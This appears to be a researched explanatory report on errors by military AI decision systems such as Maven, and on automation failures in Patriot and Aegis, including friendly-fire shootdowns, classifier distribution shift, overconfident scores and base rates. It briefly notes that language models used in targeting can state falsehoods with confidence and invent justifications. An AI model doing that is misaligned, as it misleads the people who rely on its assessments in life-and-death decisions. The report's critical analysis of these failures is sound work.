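# Decision Errors by Military AI in Multi-Domain Operations, and the Danger of Relying on It Without Human Supervision

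## What military AI decision systems do and where people fit in

Military AI decision systems are computer programs that help armed forces find targets, follow friendly and enemy units, and choose what to do next. Most are decision-support systems, which analyse data and offer people assessments, targets or courses of action but do not use force themselves. An officer might use one to learn which objects in last night's satellite images look like missile launchers, or which aircraft could reach a launcher soonest. The system's answer can be wrong, and people may use weapons based on it.

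According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, armed forces in the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have brought AI into targeting. Outsiders know most about the American system, Maven, because officials and its manufacturer have talked about it freely and because it was used heavily in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

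### More data than staffs can read

Multi-domain operations coordinate military action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. One example is Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described it as a round-the-clock effort from all five domains, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury*. In such a campaign, a satellite may find a radar, a cyber unit may disrupt it and a ship may fire the missile that destroys it, so their staffs need the same information at the same time.

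Each domain also has its own sensors, and people have to analyse what they collect. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States had more drone cameras than trained analysts, and some footage went unwatched, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told the centre in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a day of the company's images. Incompatible data formats made the shortage worse. Analysts went from terminal to terminal, sometimes carrying printouts, and Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that staffs spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

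The software appeals to commanders because it helps them work faster. They have to take in a great deal of information quickly and make life-and-death decisions based on it, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in a review of these systems. A mobile launcher may drive away, or fire, while analysts are still conferring. In Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 during the Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American officials also value the speed in a long campaign because it lets them hit Iranian forces again before those forces can rebuild.

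Officials also hope AI will reduce mistakes. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, argues that people and machines both make mistakes when they work alone and that a good team of the two would make far fewer. This is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for gains in speed. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but gives no error rates to support this. Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early American use of AI in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

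### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, at first to identify objects in drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, then became the main contractor. "Maven" now refers to a family of programmes, and the Maven Smart System is the platform people use. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a book about the project, called the platform "Google Earth for war", a map covered in dots that each show a location's coordinates and elevation, what is there, and whether it is friend or foe.

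The map draws on satellite and drone images, radar signals, electronic communications and written intelligence reports. The version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. The system produces labelled objects on the map, lists of targets, ranked options for striking them, and text.

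The text comes from large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of writing to answer questions and draft prose. Palantir connected Maven to Claude, a model made by Anthropic, in late 2024. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic early in 2026, after the company refused to drop terms barring fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. By June, Stanley had said under oath that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was in use in Maven, according to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*.

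Staff can question language models in plain English and have them summarise libraries of reports. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, says the models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, develop courses of action, and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An anonymous official at the same agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, though this is one insider's estimate. Interpreting intent is also a very different task from counting lorries. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about what people will do, for which nobody has accurate models. It also warns that language models can present false information with confidence and invent justifications for it.

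### One target, from detection to damage assessment

"Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Suppose a lorry carrying a missile launcher is parked beside a warehouse. The example is hypothetical, but Maven performs each of the software functions described below, according to CSIS, Klare or Pentagon officials.

A drone films a lorry. A classifier, a program that assigns an object or signal to a category such as "lorry" or "missile launcher", processes the video, and a labelled yellow box appears around the lorry on an analyst's screen. The analyst confirms or rejects the label. When the classifier misses an object, no box appears, and no person will consider the object unless someone else is watching that feed.

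Once the analyst agrees, the lorry gets a record and target development begins. This is the work of identifying, describing and checking a possible target before anyone approves a strike on it. Maven puts radio intercepts, radar data and earlier reports about the place on the same map, and a language model can draft a summary. Staff also have to compare the location with the no-strike list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces must not attack.

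Software then turns the record into a recommendation. Klare reports that commanders can call up targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and have the system rank them by strategic importance. For the lorry, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or missile units that could hit it, and the user compares them on time to strike, distance and fuel. The system can also suggest the munition and the direction of attack. Each of these rankings reflects someone's earlier judgement about what counts as important and how heavily to weigh delay.

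A commander, advised by military lawyers, must now decide whether the strike is lawful. The law of war requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. Maven can help by showing where civilians and friendly forces are, but Palantir's list of the system's baseline capabilities, which is not exhaustive, does not include legal review. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today.

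Once approval is given, the user can order the strike from the same screen. Stanley has said that going from identifying a target to acting on it used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. That process was slow, but it meant that several people saw the information, and any of them might have noticed a mistake. Moving the work to a single screen removes some of those unplanned checks along with the delay.

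After the strike, the sensors collect new data. The system can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. If the reports wrongly show the launcher intact, the lorry may go back on the list.

### How heavily the United States used Maven against Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) puts at ten times what was possible before the system existed. That averages one target every 86 seconds across the whole force, but the average is a poor guide to how long anyone looked at each target, since many teams work at once and staffs can prepare files before a war starts. Stanley's sworn statement gives a total of 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate cited by Al-Monitor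 (2026). U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 11,000 targets by 28 March, and the White House counted more than 13,000 over the first 38 days.

A slightly higher number, 13,500, also circulates. It comes from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, whose written testimony for a Senate committee in May, *Statement for the Record* (Cooper, 2026), put the campaign at "over 13,500 strikes", in a passage that the news digest Daily Alert quotes. Cooper was counting strikes, not targets, and one target can take several strikes. He was also describing work "in coordination with" Israeli forces, and WorldPorts' *U.S. Admiral Says Operation EPIC FURY Rolled Back ‘40 Years’* takes the total to include Israeli strikes. Hudson (2026), in the opinion article *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American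 strikes and links to the Reuters report as the source. Reuters published that report on 20 March, with more than two weeks of the 38 days still to run, and wrote only of "thousands of targeted strikes". Stanley has tied Maven to the 13,000 targets in general terms. But the Pentagon would not give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the system produced, and both the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance when Al-Monitor reported on it.

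The platform grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). At the peak of the campaign, users went through some 20 billion tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model takes in and puts out.

Even when an AI system ranks targets well and forces strike them quickly, the strikes may not serve any purpose. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

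### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Armed forces accept the second arrangement mostly where time is very short, as when a ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor stands ready to switch it off.

Palantir and the Pentagon describe Maven as having a human in the loop for the decision to strike. But the two terms fit single steps better than whole systems. The same platform may need an officer's approval before a strike and, an hour earlier, have sorted thousands of detections without anyone approving the sort. Hudson argues that software can determine what appears urgent, which places rise to the top of a list and which facts never appear on it, all without firing a weapon. In Hudson's view, a person who sees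 only the final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising independent judgement.

Feldstein likewise calls the time operators have for review "exceedingly small". Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House fears that approval could become a formality through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Both are outside the targeting staffs, and neither provides measurements of how long reviewers took or how often they refused. Their warnings still help identify what to ask about any human in the loop: how much time the person has, what the person can see, and whether refusing is a practical option.

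### Four sources of error

When a strike goes wrong, "the AI made a mistake" can describe four quite different events.

The fault may lie in a wrong rule or line of code, which the computer carries out exactly as written. A program might compare each new target with the no-strike list but fail to repeat the comparison when an analyst corrects the coordinates. Such a fault recurs under the same conditions, which makes it easier to find in testing, but it also affects every target that meets those conditions. Feldstein writes that small design flaws can have outsized effects because software now does so much of the work of combining intelligence.

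A classifier learns what a launcher looks like from example images, not from written rules. It may fail because it learned badly or because the scenes it is given differ from its examples. According to American officials in Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. To correct such failures, someone has to collect better images, retrain the model and test it where the forces mean to use it, because there is no faulty line of code to fix.

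Bad or outdated data can cause errors even when the code is sound and the model is well trained. A classifier may correctly recognise a building and still contribute to a disaster if the building's record is years out of date, as it apparently was for the girls' school at Minab that a missile hit on the first day of the war. The enemy can also use decoys to supply bad data. CSET lists deception and the uneven reach of commanders' own sensors among the things that skew what commanders know.

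Finally, a person may misread a correct output. An officer could mistake a list ordered by time to strike for one ordered by importance, or treat a possible launcher as a confirmed one. People can make this kind of error without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, and later investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel.

Approving a wrong recommendation is a separate kind of failure, because the error began earlier, in the code, the model or the data, and the reviewer failed to catch it. The distinction matters when officials account for a failure. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems in the Iran war largely performed as programmed while the people behind them struggled to keep up. That may well be true, but a system also performs as programmed when it follows a bad rule or uses an old record. Larry Lewis,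 who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. Lewis worries most about whether anyone checks the results afterwards, because a force that does not assess the effects of its strikes cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

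## Writing the rules and choosing how much to automate

A wrong rule is easier to study after an accident than a badly trained model, because investigators can find the rule in the program and read it. The best-documented examples come from Patriot, a mobile air-defence system that the US Army first fielded in 1984. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Its computer classifies each object on the radar, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and then either recommends firing or, in automatic mode, fires unless the crew stops it. According to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Patriot and the Navy's Aegis combat system both follow if-then rules that a person can trace, unlike Maven's classifiers.

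Engineers had to write Patriot's rules, and the Army had to decide how far crews should let the computer act on them; both the rules and the Army's decision have contributed to deaths.

### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, late in the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that the missile killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 other people, and that no Patriot air-defense battery fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, traced the failure to the way Patriot's computer handled time.

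The radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next and sets a "range gate", a window in the airspace around that point. The system then processes only what the radar detects inside the window. If an object appears there, the system treats it as a confirmed Scud. The computer bases each prediction on the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection.

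Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. For the prediction, the computer had to turn that count into seconds, which means multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form: its digits repeat without end (0.000110011001100...). Patriot's registers, the storage areas it used for arithmetic, held only 24 bits. The computer dropped the remaining digits and lost about 0.000000095 seconds on every count. Over 100 hours the loss added up:

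100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 counts per second = 3,600,000 counts

3,600,000 counts × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

A clock error of a third of a second matters because the target travels more than a kilometre and a half every second. The window moves off target by roughly the clock error multiplied by the missile's speed, and both the error and the shift grow for as long as the battery stays switched on. GAO calculated the shift for several running times.

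| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that Patriot cannot track a Scud once the window has shifted by 50 per cent, which happens after about 20 hours of running. The battery guarding Dhahran's air base had been running for over 100 hours, so its window had shifted about five times as far as that limit. (GAO's distances for the shift imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would still be about 575 metres.) The battery could not track the Scud and never engaged it, so a rule requiring human approval of engagements would have made no difference.

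The rounding had done little harm under the conditions engineers designed Patriot for. They expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour, and to run for only a few hours before moving. At that speed, eight hours of running would shift the window by less than 20 metres. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in one place and ran for days, and the targets flew two and a half times as fast.

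On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had declined to do so because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Army officials thought the Israelis were unusual in running their batteries for so long, but they corrected the software and released it on 16 February. Nobody used the data to work out how long a battery could safely run, although simple proportion gives the answer, since a 20 per cent shift after eight hours implies a 50 per cent shift after 20. On 21 February the project office warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

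Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, blames a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractor's programmers. According to Ding, the specialists gave the correction low priority because they doubted that anyone would run a battery for so long. The officials GAO interviewed attributed the delay to arranging transport in wartime. Both explanations may be true. But restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so an order to restart every eight hours, for example, would have dealt with the problem without new software. The battery could then have tried to intercept the Scud, though it might not have destroyed it.

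### Two coalition aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot did well at its main task. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. It judged eight engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. But Patriots also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three airmen.

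The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. Patriot's computer classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found fault with the classification rule. The criteria programmed into Patriot covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. A tighter rule produces fewer false positives, cases in which the system reports a target that is not there, but it is more likely to miss an unfamiliar missile. Someone has to choose between those risks for each theatre of war, but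 Patriot was deployed to Kuwait with general-purpose criteria.

Identification signals should have protected the Tornado. An IFF ("identification friend or foe") system sends a radio query, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery's encrypted query worked, but the Tornado did not answer, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and saw little of the wider air picture.

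The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises had focused more on generic threats than on false alarms. They complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence. They had little independent evidence for checking the computer's label. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile partly because it received no IFF reply, so the missing reply could not separately confirm that classification.

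After this loss, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed on 2 April, when electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. A track is a combat system's record of one detected object, with its number, position and supposed identity. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

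US Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account, in which two batteries and a command centre all took the jet for a missile, grew more confident as their reports agreed, and fired when the centre ordered a launch. The summary does not explain why they mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. If the officer did mean to fire, the lesson about launcher settings is weaker, but the confirmations are still a problem because two batteries running the same software can make the same mistake, and their agreement is then little evidence that they are right.

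The Defense Science Board noted that real targets were rare. Nine missiles arrived amid some 41,000 coalition sorties, while about 60 Patriot units kept watch. The base rate, meaning the share of real targets among all the objects a system examines, was therefore very low. The board put the number of possible Patriot sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. In a hypothetical three million sightings, a system that mistook a friendly aircraft for a threat only once per million would still make that mistake three times.

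The board also found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that Patriot batteries shared too little information with other air-defence systems. It considered the largely automatic operation suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to Iraq. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

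According to Hawley, Patriot inherited its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Letting the computer run the battle made sense for Safeguard because a nuclear war would already be under way and commanders would accept very high risks. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where mistaken identity is much more likely. Early guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode, but the Scud attacks of 1991 left too little time for a person to manage each step. Hawley writes that the Army was complacent about the automatic mode after that war and did not listen to warnings about it, including Hawley's own in 1992.

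The Navy took a different approach to similar equipment. Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers, also tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire by itself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared the two systems' modes in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* and found them closely matched.

| What the computer does | Patriot's name for it | Aegis's name for it | What the crew does |
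|---|---|---|---|
| Displays tracks | Manual identification | Manual identification | Identifies each track and decides whether to fire |
| Identifies tracks | Automatic identification | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines | Decides whether to fire |
| Picks out threatening tracks | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM | Orders each engagement |
| Fires at tracks that meet set criteria | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special | Can halt an engagement |

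The instructions for Patriot and Aegis differed. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and Kahn and colleagues describe Patriot training as rote drill. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact.

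However, the same manual told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they did not receive the correct IFF reply. That instruction is close to the reasoning that led to the loss of the Tornado. Giving people the primary role did not prevent the *Vincennes* disaster either. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis displayed the right information and the crew misread it.

A month after their study appeared, an Aegis cruiser made the same kind of mistake. On 22 December 2024, the USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the other passed a plane-length or two behind its target. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group then attacking ships in the area. According to The War Zone's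 *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF had failed on and off during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down that night. Navy officials found IFF software problems across the fleet and have since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis.

Investigators still held the captain responsible, because the information available to the ship as a whole should have prevented the launch. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists causes including too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup," meaning that the captain's team did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

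These cases do not show which service's approach is safer, because the accidents are few, the two systems work in different surroundings, and Kahn and colleagues give no error rates for either. Crews under both approaches fired on friendly aircraft after IFF failed without their knowing it. Misidentification has continued during the war with Iran. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March and that an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 on 4 December. It is not yet clear whether software contributed to the F-16's loss.

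### Automatic, supervised or manual

The case for automatic fire is simplest when a person would be too slow. A Scud travels about 100 kilometres in a minute, so it covers about 50 while an operator studies the screen for 30 seconds. During a salvo, the operator may have to decide about several missiles at once. Despite the criticism of Patriot's automatic mode, Hawley accepts that people cannot handle the details of intercepting a ballistic missile by hand. Requiring approval for every launch would, in some attacks, allow the missile to land.

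Automatic fire suits situations where almost everything that meets the firing criteria is hostile and a miss would be catastrophic. It was much less suited to the skies over Iraq in 2003. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Hawley also says the automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence what the computer does next.

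Manual control lets people use information that the rules leave out, such as a flight schedule or a radio call from a pilot. It works when there is time to think and few tracks to follow. But it is slower than automated control, and people also make mistakes, particularly under stress.

Supervised operation, with a human on the loop, is a compromise that armed forces often choose, and it gives people a job they do badly: watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews alert through a day of boredom that ends in one minute of panic. Hawley, quoted by Breaking Defense, answers that a system run by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The same applies when the crew has to approve each launch. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the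 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target.

A force can also vary the mode by threat, with automatic fire against ballistic missiles and human approval for fire against aircraft. This limits automation to the targets that need it, but a wrong label also removes the human check that might have caught it. In the F/A-18 case, by Hawley's account, the batteries were in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles, and the computer had a false ballistic-missile track. A battery that works this way needs a test of the label that does not rely on the classification rule, such as a second type of sensor or a check against known flight routes.

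### Finding a specification error before the enemy does

Specification errors recur under the same conditions and tend to show up in every unit that runs the same software. Some grow with a quantity that the designers assumed would stay small, as the clock error grew with running time. Another sign of a specification error is an accident in which the program did what its designers intended and the crew followed orders. Investigators who define a software failure as code that does not meet its requirements will find no failure in such a case, and may blame the crew. Ding gives the example of the destroyer *John S. McCain*, whose collision with a tanker in 2017 killed ten sailors. The Navy at first held the crew responsible, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

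Checking a program against its specification cannot reveal that the specification is wrong, because the test repeats the same assumption. The people who use the system have to supply the test conditions. Leaving a Patriot running for four days and comparing its predictions with a target's true position would have been enough to reveal the Dhahran error. The Army ran an endurance test only after the attack. To find the Tornado error, testers could simulate thousands of friendly flights, including landings with a failed IFF transponder, and count how many the computer labels as missiles. To find the F/A-18 error, they would need to run a rehearsal with a real battalion staff, in which someone feeds in a false track and gives the order to make the launchers ready.

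Programmes have often skipped tests of that last kind, which cover the whole system, including people. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* found ill-defined requirements, tests against inaccurate models, and projects that did not test the complete system. Ding argues that the trouble starts earlier, when the armed forces ask operators for their views only at the end of development, too late to change the basic design. Ding's counterexample is the software used in the 2021 Kabul airlift, which its developers revised repeatedly in response to users. Four case studies cannot show how often each method produces safe software, but the argument fits Dhahran well, where the decisive information came from users in Israel.

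Much of this also applies to systems that learn. As Ding points out, military AI will still run as software, and the code around a learned model has its own clocks, thresholds, modes and displays. Low base rates and badly prepared crews are just as dangerous when a learned model produces the label. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also cites the 2003 shootdowns in warning that automation can reduce human error and still introduce new kinds of mistakes.

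Engineers could narrow Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile by editing its criteria, but to correct a classifier they would have to retrain it. The retrained classifier would also be harder to check. GAO confirmed the Army's correction to the Patriot clock by redoing the key calculations. Redoing a classifier's arithmetic would show only that the computer had calculated correctly. To learn whether the classifier now recognises launchers, an auditor would have to test it on new images.

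## Training and testing systems that recognise targets

To build a classifier, engineers gather images of launchers, lorries and other objects, and people label each one. The untrained classifier is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out roughly random. For each image, the formula produces a score for every possible label. A training program compares the scores with the human label, then nudges each weight in the direction that would reduce the error. After many passes through the collection, the formula labels most of the training images correctly. Engineers then test it on images they held back from training, because a formula with so many weights can fit the quirks of its training images without capturing what launchers have in common.

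Radar tracks and other signals can also serve as training examples, provided the targets have what the Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US military academy, calls "definable signatures". More data lets an algorithm pick up finer detail, but only up to a point. Training one algorithm for Project Maven might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project.

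The collection also needs pictures of things that are not targets. From above, a crane lorry or a fuel tanker can look much like a missile launcher. If the collection contains few such vehicles, the training program has few chances to correct that mistake, and the finished classifier may flag them all as launchers. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), writes in *Sensing the Threat* that these negative examples often matter as much as positive ones. Pierson adds that targeting needs finer labels than most analysis does. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while a targeting team may have to tell a Russian T-72 from a T-90. Images for that purpose are hard to get and go out of date as enemies modify their equipment, and secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the data they need for retraining.

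### New terrain and new viewing angles

Training teaches a classifier to use any feature that correlates with the right label, even if that feature is not part of the object. If every launcher in the training data stands on sand, the colour of the sand helps to reduce the training error and so influences the classifier's score. The classifier may then do badly where the ground is green because of distribution shift, a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use.

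Manson's book describes a similar case, in which models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Maven had similar trouble in Ukraine in 2022. Its image models had been trained on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that they were useless at first for monitoring the movement of refugees. *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026), reports that the models did not work on snow or tanks either. American staff gathered more satellite images and had the contractors retrain the models overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and the models began to detect objects. Because retraining has to wait for such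 images, a classifier is likely to perform worst in the first days of a war in a new place.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article from the news site Defense One, describes a US Air Force experiment that Major General Daniel Simpson discussed in 2021. An experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, and it performed well under ideal conditions. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the experiment cannot show which change caused the drop. The article also does not give the number of images used in the tests. The result is good evidence that performance can collapse, but it is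 little help in estimating how often this will happen.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Makers of driverless cars address this problem by collecting more varied data, but Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to photograph from every side than pedestrians. Armed forces often have plenty of overhead imagery but very little of any other kind. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic data, which are artificial images generated from real ones. These can show targets from angles and in weather that nobody has photographed. But if the artist or program that made the images got a launcher's shape slightly wrong, the classifier will learn the wrong shape, and testing it on more synthetic images will not reveal the error.

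Pierson is more optimistic about the technology, and argues that newer foundation models, which developers train on very broad collections of data before adapting them to a task, need fewer labelled images to work with new sensors and in new places. If so, distribution shift should do less damage now than in 2021 or 2022. A force would still need labelled images from the new place to test how well the model works there.

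### What a confidence score measures

Simpson was more worried that the program was "confidently wrong" than that its accuracy was low. Its confidence score was 90 per cent, but it was right about 25 per cent of the time.

A gap like that is possible because of how classifiers commonly produce the number. The formula gives each label a raw score, and a last step, the softmax function, turns the raw scores into shares that add up to one:

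confidence in label *i* = e^(score of *i*) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

Suppose an object scores 4.0 for "launcher", 1.5 for "lorry" and 0.5 for "bus". The three exponentials are about 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, which add up to 60.7. The confidence in "launcher" is 54.6 ÷ 60.7, or about 90 per cent.

This calculation only compares the three labels with one another. If the object is a combine harvester, for which the classifier has no label, the shares still add up to one and one of the three labels gets the largest share. The calculation also does not check the 90 per cent against how often the classifier has been right in the past.

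Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often the system is right, so that about 90 per cent of the objects given a score of 90 per cent are labelled correctly. Testers can check this by grouping past results by score and counting how many in each group were right. If the scores are too high, engineers can rescale them. The correction holds for conditions like those of the test, but distribution shift can undo it and also make the system less accurate. Users also need to know how to act on the scores, and Pierson says there is little military doctrine on this.

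### Why most alerts can be false

A classifier with good test results can still produce mostly false alerts if real targets are rare. If 10 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, a system that finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other vehicles will produce 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones.

Launchers flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9

Other vehicles flagged: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

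Share of alerts that are right: 9 ÷ (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15 per cent

Analysts would have to reject five or six false positives for every real launcher, and the system would miss one launcher entirely. Its maker could still truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate, because it labelled 95 per cent of the vehicles correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate on the same road.

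The result depends heavily on the base rate. In the table below, the classifier stays the same and only the number of launchers changes.

| Launchers among 1,000 vehicles | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

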